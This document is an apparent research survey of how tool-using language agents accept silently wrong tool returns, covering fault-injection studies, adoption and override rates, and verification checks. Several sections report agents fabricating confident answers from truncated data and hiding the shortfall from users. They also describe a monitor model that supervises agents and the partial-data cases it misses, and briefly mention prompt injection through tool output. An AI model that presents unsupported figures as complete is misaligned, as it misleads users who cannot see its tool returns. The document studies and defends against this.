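# Training Language Agents to Check Tool Outputs and Report Conflicts, and What It Does to Task Completion

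## How agents use tools, and how a tool can be wrong without saying so

A language agent is a large language model that acts through tools, such as search engines, databases, code interpreters, booking systems or other models. Tools let the model do more than produce text. It can look up a price that changed this morning, add a column of figures exactly or file a document, and people now use such agents for programming, research and office work. The agent's answer depends on what its tools return, and a tool can return a plausible but wrong value without an error message. An agent that accepts such values too readily shows overreliance on its tools. Its user, who usually sees only the finished answer, may in turn trust the agent more than it deserves, which is called overtrust. One proposed remedy is to train agents to check what their tools return and to report disagreements they cannot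 resolve.

### The agent loop

In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, Lambert describes a working system as model weights, tools, and a harness. The harness is the software that executes the model's tool calls and returns the results to the model.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent what the northern region sold in the third quarter. The agent has two tools, a database query and a calculator. (The example is invented, but the fault it illustrates occurs in real services.) The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model works from. It contains general instructions, a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts, and the manager's question. The model continues this text by writing a call, a structured request that names the database tool and gives the region and the dates 1 July to 30 September. The harness runs the query and appends whatever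 comes back to the context, labelled as tool output. This appended text is the tool return. The harness then runs the model again on the longer context. If the model writes another call, the process repeats. If it writes only plain text, the loop ends and the manager reads that text as the answer.

Now suppose that 2,400 orders match the query, but the database interface returns at most 1,000 rows per request, in date order, without indicating the limit. The response has a success status and 1,000 well-formed rows, the last of them from 8 August. The model passes the 1,000 amounts to the calculator, which adds them correctly to $410,000. The model then reports that the northern region sold $410,000 in the third quarter, when the true figure is $984,000.

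The call was valid, the arithmetic was right and the agent answered the question it was asked. The model receives the database's output only as text in its context, where an incomplete table looks much like a complete one. The calculator made the problem slightly harder to notice, because it reduced the partial table to a single number and dropped the dates that might have shown the table was incomplete.

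### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an error, such as a timeout or a message that an argument does not exist. If the interface had rejected the oversized request, the model would have seen the error and could have fetched the rows in batches. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure by three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall to the agent or the user. In the paper's example, which is close to the sales query, an API (the interface through which one program requests data from another) returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records".

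Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, make the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures. In their tests, a request for an account balance might return an explicit error status, or it might return the status "ok" with "#Zx!!" in place of the balance. A failure is therefore silent if it lacks an error signal, even if the output looks implausible to a person.

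The difference between silent and explicit failures matters because agents use tool outputs in later calls. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents passed the wrong value to another tool in 42.2% of follow-ups to a silent failure, but never passed on the text of an explicit error.

Real services fail this way. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests that contained plausible mistakes. Six of the 14 APIs that the team could test for page limits had the same fault as the sales query. When asked for more records per page than they allow, they returned fewer records with HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and no error. Ten of the 15 ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which for the chemistry database ChEMBL was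 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" at companies of a given size, but none when the request spelled the level "vice_president". When the request wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size range, so it had evidently ignored the filter. All these replies carried the success code.

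Neither team sampled services at random, and both sent flawed requests on purpose. Li and colleagues are also affiliated with the company whose software they used to reach the vendors. The two teams' probes show that silent failures occur in working software, but do not measure how often an agent encounters them in ordinary use.

### Conflicts, and what they leave open

An agent can notice a silent failure only if the tool's return conflicts with something else the agent has. This may be another return. If the agent also asks the database how many orders match and gets 2,400, the two returns cannot both describe the full quarter. The conflict may also be with something the user said, as when the manager mentions that September was a record month and the table has no September rows. Or it may be with the model's own knowledge. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable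 Tools*, gave 14 models doctored web search results. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they worked without a tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives more ordinary examples: a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it, a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, and a share symbol that does not belong to the company the user asked about.

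A conflict between a tool's output and what the model or user believes does not show which side is wrong. A model may remember a head of government from its training data who has since lost an election, in which case the search result that contradicts it is correct. Users misremember too. An agent that always trusted its own memory would fail in exactly the cases the search tool was meant for. Treating a correct output as wrong is also an error, called a false alarm. Other silent failures conflict with nothing the agent can see. If the 1,000 rows had come in random order, they would have been spread thinly across the whole quarter and the dates would have looked fine. Dip and colleagues stress that the faults they study produce well-formed, internally consistent responses, so only further queries can expose them.

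Prompt injection is a separate problem that also arrives through tool output. Someone plants instructions in text that a tool will return, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's files. An agent can in principle refuse every instruction that comes from a tool, and Sethi and colleagues mention training that ranks tool output below the instructions of the system prompt and the user. This ranking doesn't help with the sales query, because the 1,000 rows contain bad evidence rather than instructions. The agent has to use evidence from its tools, or it has no reason to call them.

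### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, an early paper on this problem, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested it in about the simplest form possible. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and gave the model a calculator result that they had altered. For (2 + 3) × 5, the altered result might be 21, 205 or −25, with the error in one digit, in the size of the number or in its sign. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. With the altered results, accuracy fell up to 47% below the same model's best accuracy without a tool. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

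A one-sentence warning that the tool can give incorrect answers helped some models a good deal. GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning went from 46% to 81% correct. GPT-4 was already at 86% and gained three points.

Sun and colleagues then set an easier task. They mixed the 300 altered results with 300 correct ones and asked the model only to accept or reject each, so guessing would score 50%. Without any warning, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%, though GPT-3.5 had solved only 23% of the problems when it had to answer directly using the broken calculator. The scores are not on the same scale, but they suggest that a model can often recognise a bad result when asked to check it, yet fail to act on it while solving a problem. When warned, the smaller models began to reject correct results as well.

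The paper also proposes that an error calls for intervention only if the distance *d(o, o\*)* between the tool's output *o* and the correct output *o\** exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which performance on the task suffers. A household robot sent to fetch a tomato fails if its object detector labels the tomato an apple, but a mislabelled loaf of bread on the same counter does no harm. By this standard, one missing row in 2,400 might not call for intervention, but 1,400 missing rows would.

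Later work finds the same problem in newer, far stronger models. Yang and colleagues ran their search test on several models, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 both adopted roughly half of the doctored answers.

### Why ordinary training leaves returns unquestioned

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including how it uses tools. Most attempts to teach models to check tool outputs rely on one of three methods.

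In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example runs and train the model to be more likely to write what the agent in them wrote. An example for the sales query would show an agent that receives 1,000 rows, asks for a count and fetches the rest. Preference training uses pairs of runs that start from the same situation, such as one that asks for the count and one that reports $410,000, and makes the better run more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own runs without needing examples to imitate, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring runs more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a version that judges each run by its score relative to other attempts at the same task. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model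 how to format calls and choose tools, preference training has become less popular, and frontier developers put most of their effort into reinforcement learning.

Any of these could teach an agent to doubt a return. Ordinary tool training gives models little reason to, mainly because the tools in it mostly work. Sun and colleagues noted in 2024 that the builders of API collections filter out malfunctioning interfaces. Li and colleagues make a related complaint about benchmarks. When the live APIs in one large collection proved unstable, researchers replaced them with simulators, which generate replies that fit the documentation, and documentation doesn't mention faults such as a silently dropped filter. Some bad returns do get into training, since Lambert lists dead access keys and missing data among the difficulties of building environments, but he lists them as defects. Where returns are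 nearly always correct, runs with and without a check end with the same answer and earn the same reward, and if the environment also limits the number of steps, checking can only hurt.

A common training practice may also contribute to overreliance. Developers mask tool output from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because the model should learn to write calls and use results, not to predict the database. As a result, no update in this stage directly teaches the model to expect 2,400 rows or to treat 1,000 as unusual. The effect may be limited, since the model still reads the output, its later words still depend on it, and its pretraining data included many sales tables. The link between masking and overreliance is inferred from how the training works, and it would take an experiment to confirm it.

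### Five events to keep apart

"The agent caught the error" can mean several things, which studies measure separately and which do not always occur together.

| Event | Meaning | In the sales query |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent treats the return as a possible problem | It remarks that the rows stop on 8 August |
| Checking | It takes a further step to find out whether the return is right | It asks the database for a count |
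| Adopting | Its final answer uses the wrong value | It reports $410,000 |
| Disclosing | It tells the user about a conflict or failure that it did not resolve | It adds that it could retrieve only 1,000 of 2,400 orders |
| Completing | It achieves what the user asked for | It fetches the remaining rows and reports $984,000 |

An agent can notice that a tool's result conflicts with other evidence and still use it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer used a corrupted result from a code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of those runs and contained the correct value in at least 64.2%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an earlier failure, in which agents accepted faulty data when they first saw it, showed no sign of detecting a problem, and later made up answers. The two findings come from different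 tools and models and may both hold. If so, training an agent to notice conflicts would prevent only some of the failures.

Noticing is also hard to measure, because researchers mostly infer it from what the agent writes. An agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it counts as not noticing. Kraishan had a model judge whether agents treated a tool's output as a problem. The model judged that they did in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% with a silently corrupted value, but also in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

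Completion scores can miss all of these errors. Kraishan scored recovery, meaning that the agent reaches the right result after a faulty return, by comparing the final state of the simulated files, bookings and accounts with that of a fault-free run. The states matched in 60.4% of trials with silent corruption, against 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task, a difference within ordinary variation. But this score misses cases where the agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user, because the error doesn't affect the final state.

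## When agents accept wrong tool returns

An agent can act sensibly and still use a wrong return. If a search tool is right 95 times in 100 and the agent has only a vague idea of the answer, using the result is the best policy, although it will sometimes fail. Reliance on a tool is justified when the return is more likely to be right than the answer the agent would otherwise give, and becomes overreliance when the agent's own answer is more likely to be right.

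### When the tool and the model disagree

Suppose a tool gives the right answer with probability *t*, and the model would give the right answer from memory with probability *m*. Suppose also that the two err independently and that two wrong answers never match. The tool and the model then agree only when both are right, which happens with probability *tm*, so they disagree with probability 1 − *tm*. The tool is right and the model wrong with probability *t*(1 − *m*). Given a disagreement, the probability that the tool is right is therefore

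*t*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *tm*).

If the tool is right 95% of the time (*t* = 0.95) and the model 70% (*m* = 0.70), the two disagree on 335 of every 1,000 questions. The tool is right in 285 of these cases, the model in 35 and neither in 15. The agent should therefore defer to the tool, which is right in about 85% of disagreements. If the model's accuracy is instead 99% (*m* = 0.99), the two disagree on 595 of every 10,000 questions. The tool is right in only 95 of these cases, or about 16%, so an agent that defers to it will be wrong in most disagreements.

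In general, when the tool and the agent disagree, the tool is more likely to be right whenever *t* is greater than *m*. When *t* and *m* are close, neither answer is reliable. With *m* = 0.94, the tool is right in 53% of disagreements, so the agent would do better to look for further evidence.

In practice, a model that learned a false claim from the web may find the same claim through a search, so its memory and the search result agree on a wrong answer. Neither probability is fixed, since a model may be near certain about addition but poor at logarithms. The agent also has to estimate both probabilities from the information available to it.

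The calculation implies that rejecting a bad return helps only an agent that has something better to put in its place. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older models by running the same agent with correct search results, with misleading ones, and with searches that returned no evidence. Scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, measure word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct results, 52.7 with no evidence, and 2.8 with paragraphs from the wrong pages, so misleading results were far worse for it than none. But Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 without evidence, so ignoring every bad result would have gained it almost nothing.

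### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to a corrupted value in which the agent's final answer uses that value. It includes questions the model could not have answered anyway, where deferring to the tool was the best policy. The override rate covers only questions the model answers correctly without the tool, so it focuses on cases where deferring can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues count a question as answered correctly without the tool if the model gets it right in at least two of three attempts.

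A high override rate does not prove overreliance. By the calculation above, a model that answers a question correctly two times in three should defer to a tool that is correct 95% of the time. The agent also has no confirmation during a run that its own answer would have been correct. A high override rate is stronger evidence of overreliance when the model almost never errs without the tool, or when the tool's return is plainly implausible.

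### Fourteen models and three tools

The largest measurements come from studies that inject faults on purpose. Yang and colleagues, Kraishan, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* all use this method, which lets researchers know the correct answer and compare models on the same error. Their rates describe what agents do once a fault has reached them, not how often agents fail in deployment, which also depends on how often real tools return wrong values and what those values look like.

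Yang and colleagues tested web search on 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fit the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, this plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A second version gave an unrelated value, "11", and a third gave an invented name, "Teslan Fengrave".

The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that reads a document and summarizes it. The main agent received a five-sentence summary, without the source text, in which the team had replaced one main claim with a false one. The corrupted summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.

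The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. For the plausible version, the team multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is about 7.047. With a factor of 1.2, the agent would see 8.456 or 5.872, or either number with a minus sign.

The table gives the means across 14 models for the plausible corruptions, with 95% intervals for the adoption and override rates.

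| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% (65.3–70.7) | 56.4% (52.9–59.8) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% (31.9–48.5) | 26.8% (14.9–40.7) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% (32.3–39.0) | 33.5% (30.4–36.9) |

Agents accept wrong returns most often from search, but the code results are better evidence of overreliance. The four GPT models tested solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted the altered number on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve.

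Agents adopted wrong values far more often when the values were plausible. Across all models, they adopted 56.3% of altered numbers that kept their sign and 14.7% of those whose sign flipped. The rate was 13.0% for additions and 57.1% for logarithms. An agent with a code tool has little reason to work out a logarithm by hand, so in some of these runs it may have had no answer of its own to compare with the return. That can't explain all of them, since the two Qwen models whose reasoning the team read had usually written down the correct value.

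In search, agents adopted the unrelated values in 12.6% of exposed runs and the invented ones in 36.9%. Unlike an unrelated value such as "11", an invented name looks like an answer to a question about a person.

Some deference to the doctored search results was reasonable. The team removed the correct answer from the results and altered repeated searches in the same way, so an agent that searched again found more support for the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that misleading results lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score much more when they persisted. The model scored 44.8 with correct results throughout, 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches returned correct evidence, and 4.7 when the results were misleading throughout.

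Reasonable caution about outdated knowledge explains little of the overriding. Models gave up correct answers almost as often for facts that never change (an override rate of 53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). Adoption differed more between the two categories, rising from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Larger models in the test by Yang and colleagues generally adopted fewer wrong values, though not with every tool. For both sizes of Qwen, the version that reasons before answering adopted fewer plausible wrong values than the ordinary version in all three settings. Models that resisted wrong values from one tool did not reliably resist them from another. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the plausible wrong numbers from the code tool, but 67.7% of the plausible wrong answers from search.

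The team also gave 90 of the search questions to four frontier models, with one run in each condition. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of exposed runs. On questions they had answered correctly without search, the rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. Those figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 of 13.6% to 54.5%.

*When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite relation between model strength and deference for a different kind of tool. Its agents could consult a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and those built on stronger language models did so more completely. Deferring was no less harmful for the stronger models, because they had better alternatives to give up. In terms of the earlier calculation, *m*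 had risen, but the agents behaved as if it had not. A more capable model may be better at spotting a doctored search result but no better at judging when a specialised tool is less reliable than the model itself.

### Longer tasks and two faulty tools

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with fewer models on more realistic tasks, because single questions and bare sums give an agent little else to reason about. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that require a chain of two to four facts and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers.

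On questions about long documents, where the agent relied on a sub-agent's reading report, the override rate was 91.9%. This figure is harder to interpret because some of the correct answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses. The questions had four options, and the models answered only 40.3% correctly without the report. A model guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time.

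The team then combined two tools in 54 tasks, where six models had to find a literary fact, look up a matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct returns, mean accuracy was 98.8% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 98.4% when search did. When both the fact and the calculation were corrupted, accuracy fell to 26.2% and 19.8%, respectively. Agents accepted each corrupted return about half the time or somewhat more. The resulting accuracy is close to what would be expected if they accepted each one independently, so there is little sign that encountering one bad return made them less likely to accept the other.

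### The same number from a user

Whether a model accepts a wrong value can depend heavily on where the value came from. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kind of corrupted content through a tool call, as something the user had supplied, and as background text under a context heading. For code outputs, the models adopted the corrupted content 40.2% of the time when it came through the tool, 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it appeared under the heading. The models could evidently work out the right number and reject a wrong one that did not come from their own tool call.

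In the other two settings, adoption rates were similar whether the content came from a tool or the user, so these results don't show that models generally trust tools more than people. For search, adoption was 75.4% through the tool and 77.4% when the user supplied the passages. For document summaries, it was 39.0% through the tool and 36.7% from the user.

The code comparison also changed more than the source of the wrong number. The prompt for the code tool told the agent to use it, and the agent wrote the program whose output it then read. A correct program makes its output more credible, and a model that has handed over a calculation may not repeat it. A model that reads a bare number in the user's message still has to solve the problem. The team notes that the conditions differ in tool access and in the structure of the exchange. The 38-point gap shows that resistance to wrong numbers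 in a prompt is a poor guide to resistance during tool use, but it does not establish the cause.

### Whether agents notice

Adoption rates don't show whether an agent failed to notice a bad return or noticed it and carried on. Kraishan measured noticing separately in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks using simulated file systems, share trading, travel bookings and similar services. The six models were three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The faults were a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument and a silently corrupted value. Corruption changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

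Agents treated the three announced faults as problems almost equally often (91.2% to 91.6%), although each required a different response. The 58.8% already reported for silent corruption has a wide 95% interval, from 45.7% to 71.2%. Agents evidently recognized the announced faults mostly because of the explicit error message.

Even that rate may overstate how well agents detect wrong values, because the rate for successful calls was 26.8%. Some of those cases may be false alarms by the agent, and others may be mistakes by the model that judged the transcripts, which agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of 92 trials. If such cases occur at the same rate whatever the tool returns, corruption prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have had none.

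The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to treat a result as a problem, and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Their recovery rates did not differ reliably. These findings may not conflict with the lower adoption rates of the reasoning Qwen models in the other study, because Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned, and a model can avoid a wrong value without mentioning it. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

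Telling agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received the instruction. Agents noticed silent corruption in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A warning did help GPT-3.5 with a broken calculator, but it concerned one result in a short problem, while these agents had a longer plan to carry out. Yang and colleagues had somewhat more success with an instruction to seek independent evidence when a return looked wrong.

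Noticing a fault was also only weakly related to recovering from it. When Kraishan controlled for the type of fault, agents that treated the result as a problem recovered more often. This relation weakened and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also controlled for the model.

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) separately measured agents' ability to reject a bad tool argument and their ability to recover after accepting one. The experimenters changed an argument before the tool ran, for example from London to Manchester in a weather query, so that the tool returned a correct result for the wrong request. The error led to a wrong final answer with a probability of about 0.62, ranging from 0.46 to 0.73 across models. Models that rejected bad arguments more often were not clearly better at recovering after they had accepted one, but the test covered only nine models,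 too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated.

### Why partial data is hardest

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compared more kinds of fault, using real files, databases and file permissions in an isolated environment. Four agents attempted 30 multi-step tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Every task had another route to the correct answer. The researchers sorted the results into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. An honest failure either reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. A fabrication asserted a wrong or unsupported value, including one calculated from incomplete data. For example, one agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because a truncated read returned only half the rows and the agent added those up. The $410,000 in the sales query would also count as a fabrication.

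| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Same fault again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same fault again | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Same fault again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
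| Login required | Same fault again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program error | Same fault again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Same fault again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data produced more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault. The true effect is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool return contained nothing the injector could degrade. Denied permission was the hardest fault to overcome, but most agents reported it honestly.

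Fabrication also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they answered correctly at similar rates (67.6% and 62.9%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model, though each explained only a few per cent.

To test whether the content of the return was responsible, the researchers kept the point of failure fixed and changed only that content. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit denial in 16.0%. Unlike an empty result or a denial, partial data gives the agent real, well-formed values from which it can compute a believable answer.

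The researchers call accepting faulty data on first contact "silent ingestion." When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, though repeating it would have returned the same faulty data.

Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 25.6%, so reasoning seems to catch some errors. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%. The instruction did not help with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, since an agent that believes its data is complete won't report anything missing.

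### A monitor that checks the answer

The same team tried adding a monitor, a second and stronger language model that supervises the agent. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can redirect the agent. When the agent submits a final answer, a program checks whether the main values in it appear anywhere in the tool outputs. For sums, averages and counts, the program also recomputes the result from the rows the agent retrieved. If an answer passes, the monitor checks only whether it addresses the user's question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

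The team relied on code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones among its 118 vetoes.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for all four agents, though Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers also dropped by 5.7 percentage points. Since the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents, some of the gain may have come from better advice on how to do the task. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs in which the agent took about 11 steps, and most of those calls came from the step-by-step supervision.

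The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it acts only after an error and a truncated return doesn't show one. The program that checks the final answer can also miss truncated data, because it compares the answer with the rows that the agent received, so a correct sum of half the rows passes.

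## What makes a check informative

A program that checks an agent's sum only against the rows the agent retrieved will pass a partial total as readily as a complete one, so it cannot detect missing rows. A check is useful only if it can produce different evidence when the first tool output was wrong, and if the agent then acts on that evidence.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a tool returns a wrong value in 10% of calls, and the agent checks each value by repeating the call. A correct value always comes back the same, but so does a wrong value 90% of the time, because most of the faults are in the backend and persist between calls. Out of 1,000 values, all 900 correct ones and 90 of the 100 wrong ones pass the check. The check therefore doubles the number of calls but only reduces the share of wrong values among those the agent accepts from 10% to about 9% (90 of 990).

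Now suppose the agent instead asks a separate source that is right 90% of the time and gives the same wrong value as the tool in only 2% of the cases where the tool is wrong. It confirms 810 of the 900 right values and 2 of the 100 wrong ones, so when the two agree, the value is wrong in 2 of 812 cases, or about 0.25%. The separate source is a good check because it rarely makes the same mistake as the tool, even though it is no more accurate overall.

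Let *a* be the probability that the check agrees with a wrong return, and *b* the probability that it agrees with a right one. Agreement multiplies the odds that the return is wrong by *a*/*b*. In the example, these odds start at 1 to 9. Agreement from the repeated call (*a*/*b* = 0.9) lowers them to 1 to 10, and agreement from the separate source (*a*/*b* = 0.02/0.9) lowers them to 1 to 405. When *a* equals *b*, agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If the faults are permanent, more repeats don't help, because the hundredth call will confirm the same 90 wrong values as the second.

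Disagreement is harder to use. The repeated call disagrees with the original 10 times in 1,000, and each disagreement exposes a real fault. The separate source disagrees 188 times. If its errors are otherwise unrelated to the tool's, the tool is right in 90 of those cases, the separate source is right in another 90, and neither is right in 8. An agent that dropped the tool's value whenever the separate source disagreed would discard 90 correct values, so it needs more evidence before choosing.

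A check is independent if the fault does not affect it in the same way as the original result, so it can sometimes use the same source. In the sales query, repeating the request returns the same incomplete table, but a count from the same database shows that rows are missing, because the page limit does not apply to counts. Separate sources can also share a fault, as when two websites copy the same mistaken press release.

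### Running the task again

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark that lets researchers see what evidence a check returned. An agent answers questions about small invented tables of sales, marketing campaigns, stock or clinic data, few longer than a dozen rows. A program between the agent and its tools runs each call properly and then edits the result. In one example, the table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent reads that Store A did. The amount is correct, so checking whether it is plausible would not reveal the error. Other edits scale a total, swap a treatment group with its control group, or supply an outdated description of a column. The source table never changes, so the agent can still find the right answer by looking at the rows.

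The scoring records checking, adoption and recovery separately for every run in which the agent received an edited result. An agent checks if it makes a new, relevant tool call after the edited result. Remarking that the figure "may need verification" does not count. The agent adopts the edited result if its final answer matches it, and recovers if it gives the right answer after checking or pointing out a discrepancy. Counting checks alone would credit an agent with good behaviour even if it checked and still adopted the wrong value.

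Editing tool results lowered GPT agents' success rate on 118 tasks in three software frameworks, from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures understate the harm from an edited result, because in 14% to 26% of the runs no edited result reached the agent.

In these runs the program edited only the first eligible result and later calls returned correct output, so checking and recovery rates were similar. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents checked in 21% of runs with a scaled total and recovered in 22%. With an outdated column description, they checked in 67% and recovered in 65%. Agents often did not check, but those that did seem mostly to have found the right answer.

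Tao and Yin then compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks, including a control that runs the task twice and keeps the second answer. The second run receives no warning and does not see the first answer.

| Set-up | Success with edited results | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 16.9 s |
| Two runs, second answer kept | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Second run told to check the first answer | 90% | 33.6 s |
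| The same, with a checklist in both runs | 97% | 39.8 s |

The plain second run gained 11 points over a single run (95% interval 5.6 to 17.1), and neither set-up with verification instructions did better. By the time the second run started, the program had usually made its one edit, so the agent could read clean data even if it had no reason to suspect a problem. Without the plain second run as a control, an experimenter who added a verification step would have attributed this gain to the instruction.

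The low score for checking the first answer may be partly a scoring error. People rescored 20 of the tasks and gave that set-up 100%, up from the automatic scorer's 80% and equal to the plain second run. Overall, the scorer agreed with people on success in 96% of 200 runs. The comparison gives no sign that verification instructions help when a second attempt already brings clean evidence, but it does not show that they do harm.

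### When the check is wrong too

A second attempt loses its advantage if the fault can recur. In another part of ToxicBench, the program edited each eligible result with a fixed probability, from 25% to 100%. Over 1,572 runs, all with one of the two-run set-ups, agents adopted a wrong answer after a check 101 times. In 78 of these cases, every relevant check had also returned edited evidence. In the other 23, at least one check returned unedited evidence, but the scorer could match that evidence to the right answer in only one case. In most of the 101 cases, the agent apparently had no better evidence available.

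A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence. On 24 questions about three public datasets, agents that saw fully corrupted evidence got every answer wrong. In a second stage, agents either started afresh or continued from the saved transcript, which still contained the bad evidence. They tried each approach twice per question. With clean new evidence, 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 continuations were correct. With corrupted new evidence, none were. The experiment fixed the initial tool call and the answer format, which made good evidence unusually easy to use.

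Dip and colleagues also found that the benefit of repeating a call depends on how long the fault lasts. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool workflows, they had the harness send every call twice and show the agent only the second response. This raised task success from 39.9% to 60.4% when the fault affected only the first call to a tool, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% when it affected every call. It also duplicated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

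The silent faults the team found in public research APIs are persistent. A service that ignores a misnamed filter, for example, will ignore it every time. Given slightly wrong documentation for nine of these services, agents running on seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without a repeated request and 89.5% with one.

### Queries that expose a fault

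A different query can reveal even a lasting fault. Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard on this idea. In an invented example, a catalogue holds 150 samples that passed quality control, of which 60 are tumour samples and 90 are not. After the agent asks for tumour samples that passed, the harness sends two more queries, one for non-tumour samples that passed and one for all samples that passed. If the service works, the tumour and non-tumour counts must add up to the total, 60 + 90 = 150. If it ignores the tumour filter, all three queries return 150 and the counts don't add up.

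In symbols, let *N*(*F*) be the count for the full filter *F*, let *G* be the same filter without one condition *C*, and let ¬*C* mean that the condition does not hold. Then

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*G* and ¬*C*) = *N*(*G*).

The harness tests each condition in turn, using two extra queries for each. The equation assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it, so missing values can break it. It can also break if the total changes between queries. A simpler version changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes. On the public APIs, this caught 26 of the 28 filter names that the service had ignored.

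All this evidence comes from the service being checked. It is informative because most faults break the relation between the counts, but some do not. The team built an API that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other answers to match. The full check caught at most 2.8% of the inflated counts, and only an outside source could have exposed the rest.

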